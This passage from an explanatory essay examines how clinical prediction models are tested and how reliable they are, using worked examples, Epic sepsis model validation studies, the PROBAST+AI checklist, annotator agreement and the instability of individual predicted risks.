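The last row describes what people usually hope a preventive drug will do. If the drug works, it lowers the high-risk group's risk towards that of the others, so the model separates the two groups less well and its AUC falls.

Calibration is more revealing, since in the radiotherapy example the model predicts that 40 patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20 do. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that good calibration does not mean a model is useful for decisions. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, outcomes in each group have not changed. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions, which goes a little too far, because the predicted outcome is rarely the only one that matters. If radiotherapy had done nothing for patients with fast-growing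 tumours, stopping it would have left survival and calibration unchanged and spared them the side effects.

Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and most models have many predictors, so a hospital can't simply look up its case in the table. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which the treatment could help one group and hurt the other, and harmful self-fulfilling models still occurred. Their 2023 preprint of the paper reports that the AUC of such models can rise by more than 0.1. The simulations show that this can happen without extreme treatment effects, but they don't show how many models in use behave this way.

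### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

The most direct remedy is a model that estimates a patient's risk if she goes home and her risk in intensive care, instead of a single risk under the care similar patients usually received. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention.

Suppose a second hospital has 1,000 patients with condition A and sends only half of them to intensive care, mostly the severe cases.

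| | Intensive care | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 32 of 400 die (8%) | 30 of 100 die (30%) |
| Mild cases | 2 of 100 die (2%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) |
| All | 34 of 500 die (6.8%) | 70 of 500 die (14%) |

The bottom row makes intensive care look less useful than it is, because the patients there were sicker to begin with. To correct this, an analyst averages the risk for each severity over all 1,000 patients, half of whom are severe. The risk is (8% + 2%)/2 = 5% in intensive care and (30% + 10%)/2 = 20% at home. This is a simple case of G-computation.

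The two estimates together also show how much an intensive care bed would help, which a single risk estimate does not. Intensive care lowers the risk by 15 percentage points for condition A and doesn't lower it for condition B, although the first hospital's records made B look more dangerous. Balcarcel and colleagues object that ordinary prediction models are built on the assumption that benefit rises or falls steadily with risk, which isn't always true. Some patients with a high risk of death are beyond the help of ECMO, while others, such as some transplant patients, may gain a great deal from it.

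The correction works only if the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If nobody had recorded severity, the analyst couldn't have corrected the 6.8% and 14%. The method also requires that some patients of each type received each treatment, so it wouldn't have worked at the hospital that sent everyone with A to intensive care. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore prefer data from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Chislett and colleagues add that the method needs a record of every intervention, which most of the British health service can't supply.

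When data lack the information analysts need, they sometimes use other variables in its place. Peek and Rodrigues describe a study in which De Vries and colleagues used Dutch insurance claims from 35,919 patients to estimate whether rehabilitation after heart disease prolongs life. The claims did not show how well each patient's heart worked, so the researchers used 99 other variables, such as prescriptions for digitalis, a drug that doctors typically give to patients with weak hearts. They estimated that rehabilitation lowered mortality by 35%, much more than trials usually find. The trials had mostly enrolled low-risk, middle-aged men, so the true benefit may be larger among ordinary patients. It may also be that healthier patients were more likely to attend and the 99 variables didn't capture this difference in health. The claims alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

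### Trials of the model

A hospital group can also test the model in a cluster-randomised trial, as it would test a drug. Researchers randomly assign wards or hospitals to use the model or not, then compare patients' outcomes. The trial directly measures the effect of the decisions, so it can detect harm that the AUC doesn't show. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive six months on the wards without the model and 40% on the wards with it.

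Detecting a difference that large would take about 400 patients in each arm, and more if the trial randomizes whole wards, since patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other. Most models have smaller effects and would need far larger trials. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients and treatments may have changed enough that the model needs updating. The result may also not apply to hospitals with different patients and routines.

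### Patients whose clinicians do not see the score

A third remedy keeps a model up to date after hospitals have begun to use it. The health service chooses some patients as a hold-out set. Their clinicians don't see the score but can still give all the usual treatments. Developers retrain the model only on the hold-out set, so its earlier predictions have not affected the new training data. In the sepsis example, 40% of such patients would still develop low blood pressure, and the retrained model would keep the right figure.

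A hold-out set wouldn't have solved the asthma problem. Doctors who never saw a score would still have sent patients with asthma to intensive care, and a model retrained on those patients would still predict lower risk for patients with asthma. Hold-out sets make it possible to estimate risk under usual care, but doctors need that estimate only if the score is meant to prompt something beyond usual care.

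The cost falls on the patients in the hold-out set, who go without a score that may help them. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing them:

- **Choosing individuals at random** gives the most representative data, but nobody asks the patients for consent.
- **Choosing whole hospitals or areas at random** means that neighbours get the same care, but care then depends on where a patient lives, and the chosen places may be unusual.
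- **Asking for volunteers** respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other people, as they do in UK Biobank, and the retrained model may be worse for everyone else.

Holding out individual patients has another weakness if one doctor treats both hold-out patients and patients whose scores she sees. After a year, she may have learned which patients tend to get high scores and treat her hold-out patients accordingly.

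*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and the patients whose outcomes keep full weight may be unusual. For example, if doctors ignored a pessimistic score because a patient looked better than the score implied, her survival is weak evidence about other patients with the same score.

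Whether a hold-out set is acceptable depends on how quickly a missing score could cause harm. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set could be justified for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency admission to hospital within a year. General practitioners can look up the scores but consider many other things too, so a missing score would probably do little immediate harm. They reject a hold-out set for the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts the staff. A missing alert could kill the patient, and someone that ill can't properly consent to go without it. But an inaccurate score is also most dangerous in such a setting, and successful treatment after an alert would make a retrained model underestimate the risk.

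## What does a good test score show about validity?

A good test score shows that a model's predictions agree with the labels in the test data. Those data may have the same faults as the training data, and a test can expose a fault only if the test data lack it or have it to a different degree.

Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 pneumonia patients died within 30 days, but 200 of them died at home and are recorded as survivors. The recorded risk is then 8% instead of 10%. A model built on these records will predict about 240 deaths among 3,000 patients set aside at random, and the records will show about 240. The predictions will also match the records for next year's patients, and for patients at a second hospital that misses deaths at home. They will differ only at a hospital that links its records to the death register, where the model predicts that 8% of similar patients will die and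 10% do. Even there, the staff may conclude that their patients are sicker, because the score doesn't show why the figures differ.

| Test data | Faults the test can expose | Faults it usually hides |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of the same dataset | Overfitting | Any fault in how the hospital chose, measured or labelled its patients |
| Later patients at the same hospital | Changes in patients, treatment or coding | Faults that persist from year to year |
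| Patients at another hospital | Reliance on local scanners, habits or patient mix | Faults that the two hospitals share |
| Live patients, with the scores hidden from staff | Predictors that arrive late or not at all in practice | Faults in the labels |
| Live patients, with staff acting on the scores | Too many alerts, or alerts that come too late | What would have happened without the alerts |

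### Splits, later years and other hospitals

Researchers often describe the two parts of a random split as independent. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call this a misnomer, because both parts come from the same source. A split can still reveal overfitting, which can be large. They fitted models to samples of 200 to 10,000 patients from a trauma trial and tested each model on the patients used to fit it. In the small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to almost 1, although a model fitted to all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815.

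They still advise against random splits. In a small dataset, a split leaves too few patients for both fitting and testing, and in a very large one there is little overfitting to find. They prefer bootstrapping, in which developers draw many new samples from the dataset, repeat the whole fitting process on each, and measure how much better each model does on its own sample than on the full dataset. Subtracting the average difference from the original AUC estimates the AUC for new patients of the same kind. Bootstrapping uses the data better, but like a random split, it can't reveal problems with the records themselves, because every sample comes from them.

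A random split can fail to reveal what a model relies on. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on randomly held-out patients. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, build, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The drop to 0.67 does not in itself indicate a fault, because age and falls do affect the risk of a fracture. The further drop suggests that the network had relied on how the hospital handled its patients. The researchers could find this out only because they had recorded the scanner and the urgency.

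Testing a model on later patients can reveal changes in how well its predictions match outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the model's growing overestimate of risk.

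Scores usually fall when researchers test a model in other places, but a flaw in the model isn't always the reason. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 104 models of heart disease had a median AUC of 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on other data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68. The new patients came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar people, who are harder to rank by risk.

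Developers who have data from several places can leave out each place in turn, fit the model to the rest and test it on the one left out. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation. The developers of a COVID-19 model did this with nine regions of the UK and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that the model ranks patients by risk about equally well across the country, though all nine regions share a national health service and its record-keeping practices.

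### Epic's sepsis model and its label

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much a test score can depend on the label. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It is a form of logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

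In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these (about 12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

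In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained to Malcom why the two AUCs differed. Epic had counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, although hospitals bill differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used different definitions of sepsis and its onset.

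A later result supports this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital that tested the model against its own billing codes might therefore have confirmed Epic's claim.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. This may justify the number of false alarms, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the benefit could be real,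 but the hospital would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of them.

Results from other outside tests varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally scored lower in outside studies than in Epic's own reports. TechTarget gives the review's average AUC for the sepsis model as 0.65.

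### Predictions that come too late

A correct prediction is of little use if the doctor has already acted on the same suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original Epic model on 77,582 hospital stays, again in Michigan, a state that had supplied none of Epic's training data. The study repeated the evaluation with the same scores but changed which ones it counted. It treated a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

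| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered something on the list before the patient met the criteria. The model included antibiotics among its predictors, so part of its accuracy came from the clinicians' decisions. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, which occurs when a predictor contains information about the label that a user would not yet have, or would not need, when the prediction is supposed to help.

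The scoring method may account for some of the fall. The researchers gave each hospital stay its highest score in the period counted. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances to get a high score. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that prediction is harder early in a stay. But the Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The finding that the Epic model gave no useful warning before clinicians acted seems sound, at least for that hospital.

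Even a prediction that comes before the official onset of sepsis may be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when they read a written case for a study than when they work on a busy ward. Still, many doctors may already suspect sepsis when a model predicts it three hours before the official onset.

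### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own patients. Its label is Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from a culture and antibiotics in the record.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, just after each had started using it. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert.

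| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions from before clinicians ordered a culture, lactate test or antibiotics, the new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new version therefore seems to have overcome much of the weakness that Kamran and colleagues found. But a threshold of 14 in Michigan flagged the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 in Atlanta,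 so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

These AUCs leave out some of the patients who most needed help. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time, who made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan. The label also counts only patients whom staff eventually tested and treated, so cases they missed entirely don't lower the AUC.

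Because staff could see the alerts, an alert might also have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, helping to create the label that made the alert look right. Wong and colleagues considered this and found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived. They also noted that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system that had trained it on about 250,000 earlier ones. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.89 when the label was Sepsis-3, 0.94 when it was the definition used in Medicare's quality reporting, and 0.85 when it was the CDC's surveillance definition.

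The AUC also depended on which patients were included. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues concluded that the model did about as well when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results for cultures and antibiotics support this, but counting only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision also rose, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset, and about 11% of its alerts were right.

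### Why alarms fail where illness is rare

The share of a model's alarms that are correct can fall sharply when a hospital moves the model from a setting where an illness is common to one where the illness is rare. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have the illness (80% sensitivity) and 10% of those who don't (90% specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each setting.

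| | 10% of patients are ill | 1% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients who trigger an alarm | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Healthy patients who trigger an alarm | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Alarms that are right | 80 of 170 (47%) | 8 of 107 (7.5%) |

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

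The model is equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones in both settings, and its AUC can be the same. But the second setting has more healthy people to set off false alarms and fewer ill people to set off true ones. A doctor who has read that about half of the alarms are right, and trusts them in the second setting, will be wrong about 12 times in 13.

Sensitivity and specificity rarely stay fixed in practice. At MetroHealth 20% of alerts were correct, compared with 13% in Michigan, even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth. The difference arose because specificity was much higher at MetroHealth. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Half of the visits to MetroHealth lasted less than about five hours, and these patients were probably easier to recognise as free of sepsis than Michigan's more complicated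 patients. A hospital therefore can't use the developer's figures and its own rate of illness to work out what share of its alerts will be false, and has to measure it.

### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A successful test shows only how the model performed in one setting at one time. They also object to calling a model validated if its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, cut-offs that they say have no scientific basis.

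Their figures for a COVID-19 model show how much one test can mislead. Other researchers tested the model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but in a new group it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths varied even more, from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that adopted the model might therefore find that it predicted about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

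They also point out that better measurements can make a model's predictions worse. This happened when a hospital with accurate blood pressure cuffs adopted the pneumonia model, which had been fitted to measurements from cuffs that read 10 mmHg too low. Staff who thought of data as a copy of reality would expect more accurate readings to improve the predictions.

One objection to this argument is that if "validated" means certain to work for every future patient, no drug or blood test is validated either, yet hospitals have to decide what to use. Van Calster and colleagues partly accept this, saying that good results from dozens of varied and recent tests would be reassuring, though not a guarantee. Performance also varies less for some models than for others, as the narrow range of AUCs across the UK's regions shows. The argument is best read as a reason to report where, when and for whom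 a model worked, and how much the results varied. This fits Bokulich and Parker's view that data should be judged by their adequacy for a particular purpose.

### Checking the model at each hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeatedly afterwards. They argue that data change too much between places and over time for one outside test to settle whether a model is safe or useful, and that developers can now update and monitor each hospital's copy separately. A shorter version in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that researchers rarely study models in real use, so external validation has in effect become the final test.

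The Epic studies support much of this. The old version's AUC at one hospital poorly predicted its AUC at another, and the new version's thresholds differed between sites even after each site trained it on local data. Wong and colleagues also note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them first.

But a hospital that trains and tests a model on its own records has the same problem as developers who split one dataset at random. If its doctors undertest one group of patients, the model will still score well each time the hospital checks it. Validating the model at a hospital with different testing habits might reveal the fault. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) therefore argue that external validation remains essential for models meant to be reliable across diverse settings.

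Small hospitals may also have too few cases to test a model. Van Calster and colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study together had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, so each would probably need most of a year to reach 100. By then the model, the patients or the coding may have changed. Feedback also complicates repeated checks, because clinicians who act on good predictions change the outcomes.

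An external test, preferably at a hospital that records and treats patients differently, shows whether the model has learned something that doesn't depend on one hospital's practices. A local test shows whether the threshold, the number of alerts and the predicted risks suit the patients at the hospital that will use the model. Skipping the external test would save money, but it would remove the check most likely to expose a fault that the hospital can't see in its own records.

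### What PROBAST+AI asks

PROBAST+AI, a checklist updated in 2025, gives reviewers a common way to decide which scores to believe when they compare prediction models built with ordinary regression or machine learning. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it, describes 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Each set covers participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

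Reviewers answer each question from "yes" to "no", or record that the study gives no information. They then judge the risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in the study have distorted its score. They also judge applicability, which is how well the study's participants, predictors and outcome fit the reviewers' own question. A flawless study of intensive care patients would have a low risk of bias but poor applicability to a family doctor's practice.

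*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rated a whole domain at high risk of bias if the answer to any question in it was "no" or "probably no". This rule makes it hard to miss a serious flaw when the other answers are good, but it also gives a study with one doubtful answer the same rating as a study that fails every question.

*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes what each domain covers. The table's last column lists aspects of the data's social origin that the domains don't directly cover.

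| Domain | What reviewers check | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Where the data came from, how people collected them, and whether the participants are representative | Why people are missing, for example because of cost, distance or mistrust |
| Predictors | How the researchers defined and processed them, and whether they are available at the time of use | Why staff ordered a test, and whether they will go on ordering it for the same reasons |
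| Outcome | How and when the researchers defined and measured it | Who had a financial reason to record it, and who never had the test |
| Analysis | Sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and overfitting | Whether a missing value means the same thing in every group of patients |

The original Epic model would do badly on the outcome questions, because its label came from billing codes and its onset time from clinicians' actions. A reviewer answering the question about predictors might not notice the problem with using antibiotic orders. An order is in the record when the model makes its prediction, so the reviewer could fairly answer that the predictor is available. To see the problem, the reviewer has to consider what the alert is for and realise that a doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably doesn't need it. The questions about leakage give the reviewer another chance to notice.

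A reviewer who knows how hospitals work could raise everything in the last column under one of the existing domains, and PROBAST+AI encourages this more than the older PROBAST did. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* describes new criteria on algorithmic bias and on how well the data represent patients. These criteria could lead a reviewer to ask whether a group is missing from the data, but not necessarily whether its members are labeled wrongly.

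The reviewer still depends on what the researchers reported. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older PROBAST as its main tool, partly because many of the studies it covered did not report details such as safeguards against leakage. Its reviewers thought ratings on the new checklist would mostly reflect gaps in reporting rather than demonstrated bias. Payment rules and access to care are probably even harder to judge from a published paper, because the researchers who trained the model may never have asked the hospital about them.

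## How reliable can a prediction be when labels, definitions and samples vary?

How reliable a prediction is depends on what varies. A pneumonia model might give a patient the same risk whichever nurse fills in the chart, but a very different risk if another doctor had labelled the training data. A reviewer can use PROBAST+AI to judge whether developers tested a model soundly. To measure the model's reliability, researchers need to change one thing that should not matter and see how much the result changes.

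| What varies | Example | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | Two doctors read the same X-ray | Their labels, or models trained on them |
| The disease definition | Two teams code "sepsis" differently | Who counts as ill, and how well a model scores |
| The training sample | Developers refit a model to other patients from the same population | Each patient's predicted risk |
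| The repeat measurement | A nurse takes a second reading, or a developer trains the same network again | The readings, or each patient's predicted risk |

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clinicians examine the same 100 patients, and each calls 30 of them ill. They agree that 20 patients are ill and 60 are well, so they agree on 80%, but part of that is luck. If each had picked 30 patients at random, both would have called about 9 patients ill (0.3 × 0.3) and 49 well (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on about 58%.

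Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two people achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when illness is rare. If two clinicians each call 10 of 100 patients ill and never pick the same one, they still agree on the other 80, but kappa is −0.11.

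Agreement between medical annotators, as measured by kappa, is often low. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) cite kappas of 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing breast lesions and 0.085 among clinical annotators looking for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports. Both are below 0.52, which counts as weak agreement on the scale the paper uses.

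### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how such disagreement affects a model. Eleven intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital labelled the same 60 patient snapshots on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each snapshot contained six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and adrenaline dose. The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's labels.

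They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 snapshots from HiRID, an intensive care dataset from elsewhere. Half the patients died within the next hour and half left intensive care alive. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, with a range of −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed somewhat more about patients who died than about those who left alive (0.267 against 0.174, on a kappa for more than two raters), but that comparison is shaky because the consultants had used the label E so rarely.

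One of the consultants gave the label E to 10% of the snapshots and the middle label C to 3%, while another gave E to about 2% and C to 37%. Both labelled consistently enough for a model to reproduce most of their labels. On the outside patients, the first consultant's model put 11.2% in the most severe group and the second's put 1.5%. A hospital that used the first model to decide who needs a senior doctor would call that doctor about seven times as often as a hospital that used the second.

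The usual remedy, a majority vote, worked badly here. A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the true cases a model finds with how often its positive predictions are right. When the researchers took the vote only among consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well, F1 rose to 0.438. They recommend checking this "learnability" before seeking a consensus. But a consultant can be hard to imitate because they weigh the six facts in a subtle way, and in this test they look much the same as a careless one.

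A model trained on only 60 snapshots can change a lot if a few labels differ, so the kappa of 0.255 probably reflects the small sample as well as differences between the consultants. But the consultants disagreed to a similar degree in their own labels. The study did not test whether a consultant would give the same snapshot the same label twice.

The choice of categories also affected agreement. In a further test, models scored five successive hours for each patient on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers sorted the weighted averages into three groups. When the extreme groups were narrow, so that only an average above 4 counted as most severe, the average kappa for patients who died was 0.33. Sorting the same averages into wider extreme groups, so that an average of exactly 4 also counted as most severe, gave a kappa of 0.59.

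### Three onsets for one definition of sepsis

A hospital can replace the annotator with a computer that applies a written rule and labels the same record the same way every time. People still have to choose the rule and decide how to code it.

Sepsis-3 does not state exactly when sepsis begins. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three interpretations that researchers use: when organ function gets worse, when doctors suspect an infection, and whichever comes first. They applied each one to MIMIC-III, an older set of intensive care records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, and trained three kinds of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The number of admissions that counted as sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the interpretation and on how many hours around the suspected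 infection they searched for organ failure.

| When sepsis begins | AUC, boosted trees | AUC, neural network | AUC, survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ function worsens | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Doctors suspect infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Whichever comes first | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

The boosted trees did best and the survival model did worst in every row, so the ranking of the models was reliable, but their scores changed with the reading used. Someone who compared the survival model's score from a paper that used the second reading (0.844) with the boosted trees' score from a paper that used the third (0.829) would pick the worse model.

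Much of the difference came from which patients remained in the study. The researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in the first four hours, so a reading that puts onset earlier excludes more patients. When they excluded the same patients under all three readings, the neural network still scored higher under the second reading than under the third, but the gap shrank from 0.063 to 0.012. Cohen and colleagues warn that the second reading's high scores are no reason to adopt it. They think the first is the most clinically meaningful, because sepsis is by definition organ failure caused by the body's response to infection.

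Different definitions of a condition disagree more than different readings of one definition. In their Massachusetts study, Dutta and colleagues scored the newer Epic model against three official definitions of sepsis. Among the same encounters, they counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC's surveillance definition and 2,366 under Medicare's. Sepsis affected one patient in 34 under Sepsis-3 and one in 84 under Medicare's definition. The AUC was highest under Medicare's definition, but a summary measure of precision was highest under Sepsis-3 (0.24, against 0.16 for Medicare's), partly because precision tends to rise when a condition is more common. A vendor could therefore honestly report that the model performs best under either definition, depending on the measure it chose.

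By contrast, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a systematic review, points out that the definition of death in hospital typically stays the same. Some sepsis studies also risk label leakage. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a 2026 review, found that several used severity scores as outcome labels, entry criteria or predictors.

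### The same AUC and a different risk

Even if everyone agreed on the labels and the definition, the model would still depend on which patients were in the training data. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, call a patient's predicted risk reliable if models built in the same way from different samples of the same population would produce similar predictions. Developers rarely have several samples, but they can imitate them by bootstrapping, as they do to check for overfitting. They refit the model on each bootstrap sample (there should be at least 200), use each refitted model to predict every original patient's risk, and look at how much each patient's predictions vary.

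In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) repeatedly refitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on resampled data. With a sample of 500 patients, 35 of whom died, 95% of the refitted models had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.82. Yet for a patient with a predicted risk of 20% in the original model, the refitted models' predictions ranged from about 0% to 80%. With all 40,830 patients in the dataset, the range was only 15% to 25%.

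The AUC can stay the same while individual predicted risks change a lot, because it depends only on how many pairs of patients are ranked correctly. If a refitted model swapped the predictions for the two patients who died in the earlier five-patient example, the first would drop from 30% to 10%, the second would rise from 10% to 30%, and the AUC would still be 5/6. A doctor who treats anyone above 15% would then treat the second patient instead of the first.

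Choices made during modelling can also change a patient's predicted risk. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a study of heart disease in English primary care, found that a statistic much like the AUC barely changed between modelling approaches, while individual patients' predicted risks varied widely. Riley and Collins fitted and then refitted random forests to data from 752 heart attack patients. With the software's default settings, patients with an original predicted risk of 10% had predicted risks between 0% and 50% in the refitted models. Limiting each tree to three levels cut the average difference between original and refitted predictions from 4.7 percentage points to 1.9.

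Larger samples help, but estimating one person's risk reliably takes far more data than estimating the average risk. In Riley and Collins's simulation with 5,000 patients, the average predicted risk stayed between 49% and 51% in 95% of models, while the prediction for a person whose true risk was 50% could still be off by about 10 percentage points.

How much this variation matters depends on the decision. If doctors act on any risk above 10%, it matters little that a patient's risk could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Riley and Collins also accept that an unstable model may improve outcomes across a population even if it is wrong for some patients. They still want stability for individuals, because a doctor usually consults a model about one person.

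### Training the same network twice

Training a neural network twice on the same data gives two different networks, because each starts from random weights and is trained on the patients in a random order. Ordinary regression mostly lacks this source of variation. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times, in simulations and on the same heart attack dataset. For large networks, changing only the random starting point changed patients' predicted risks about as much as drawing a new training sample. Logistic regression had similar overall performance but was much more stable.

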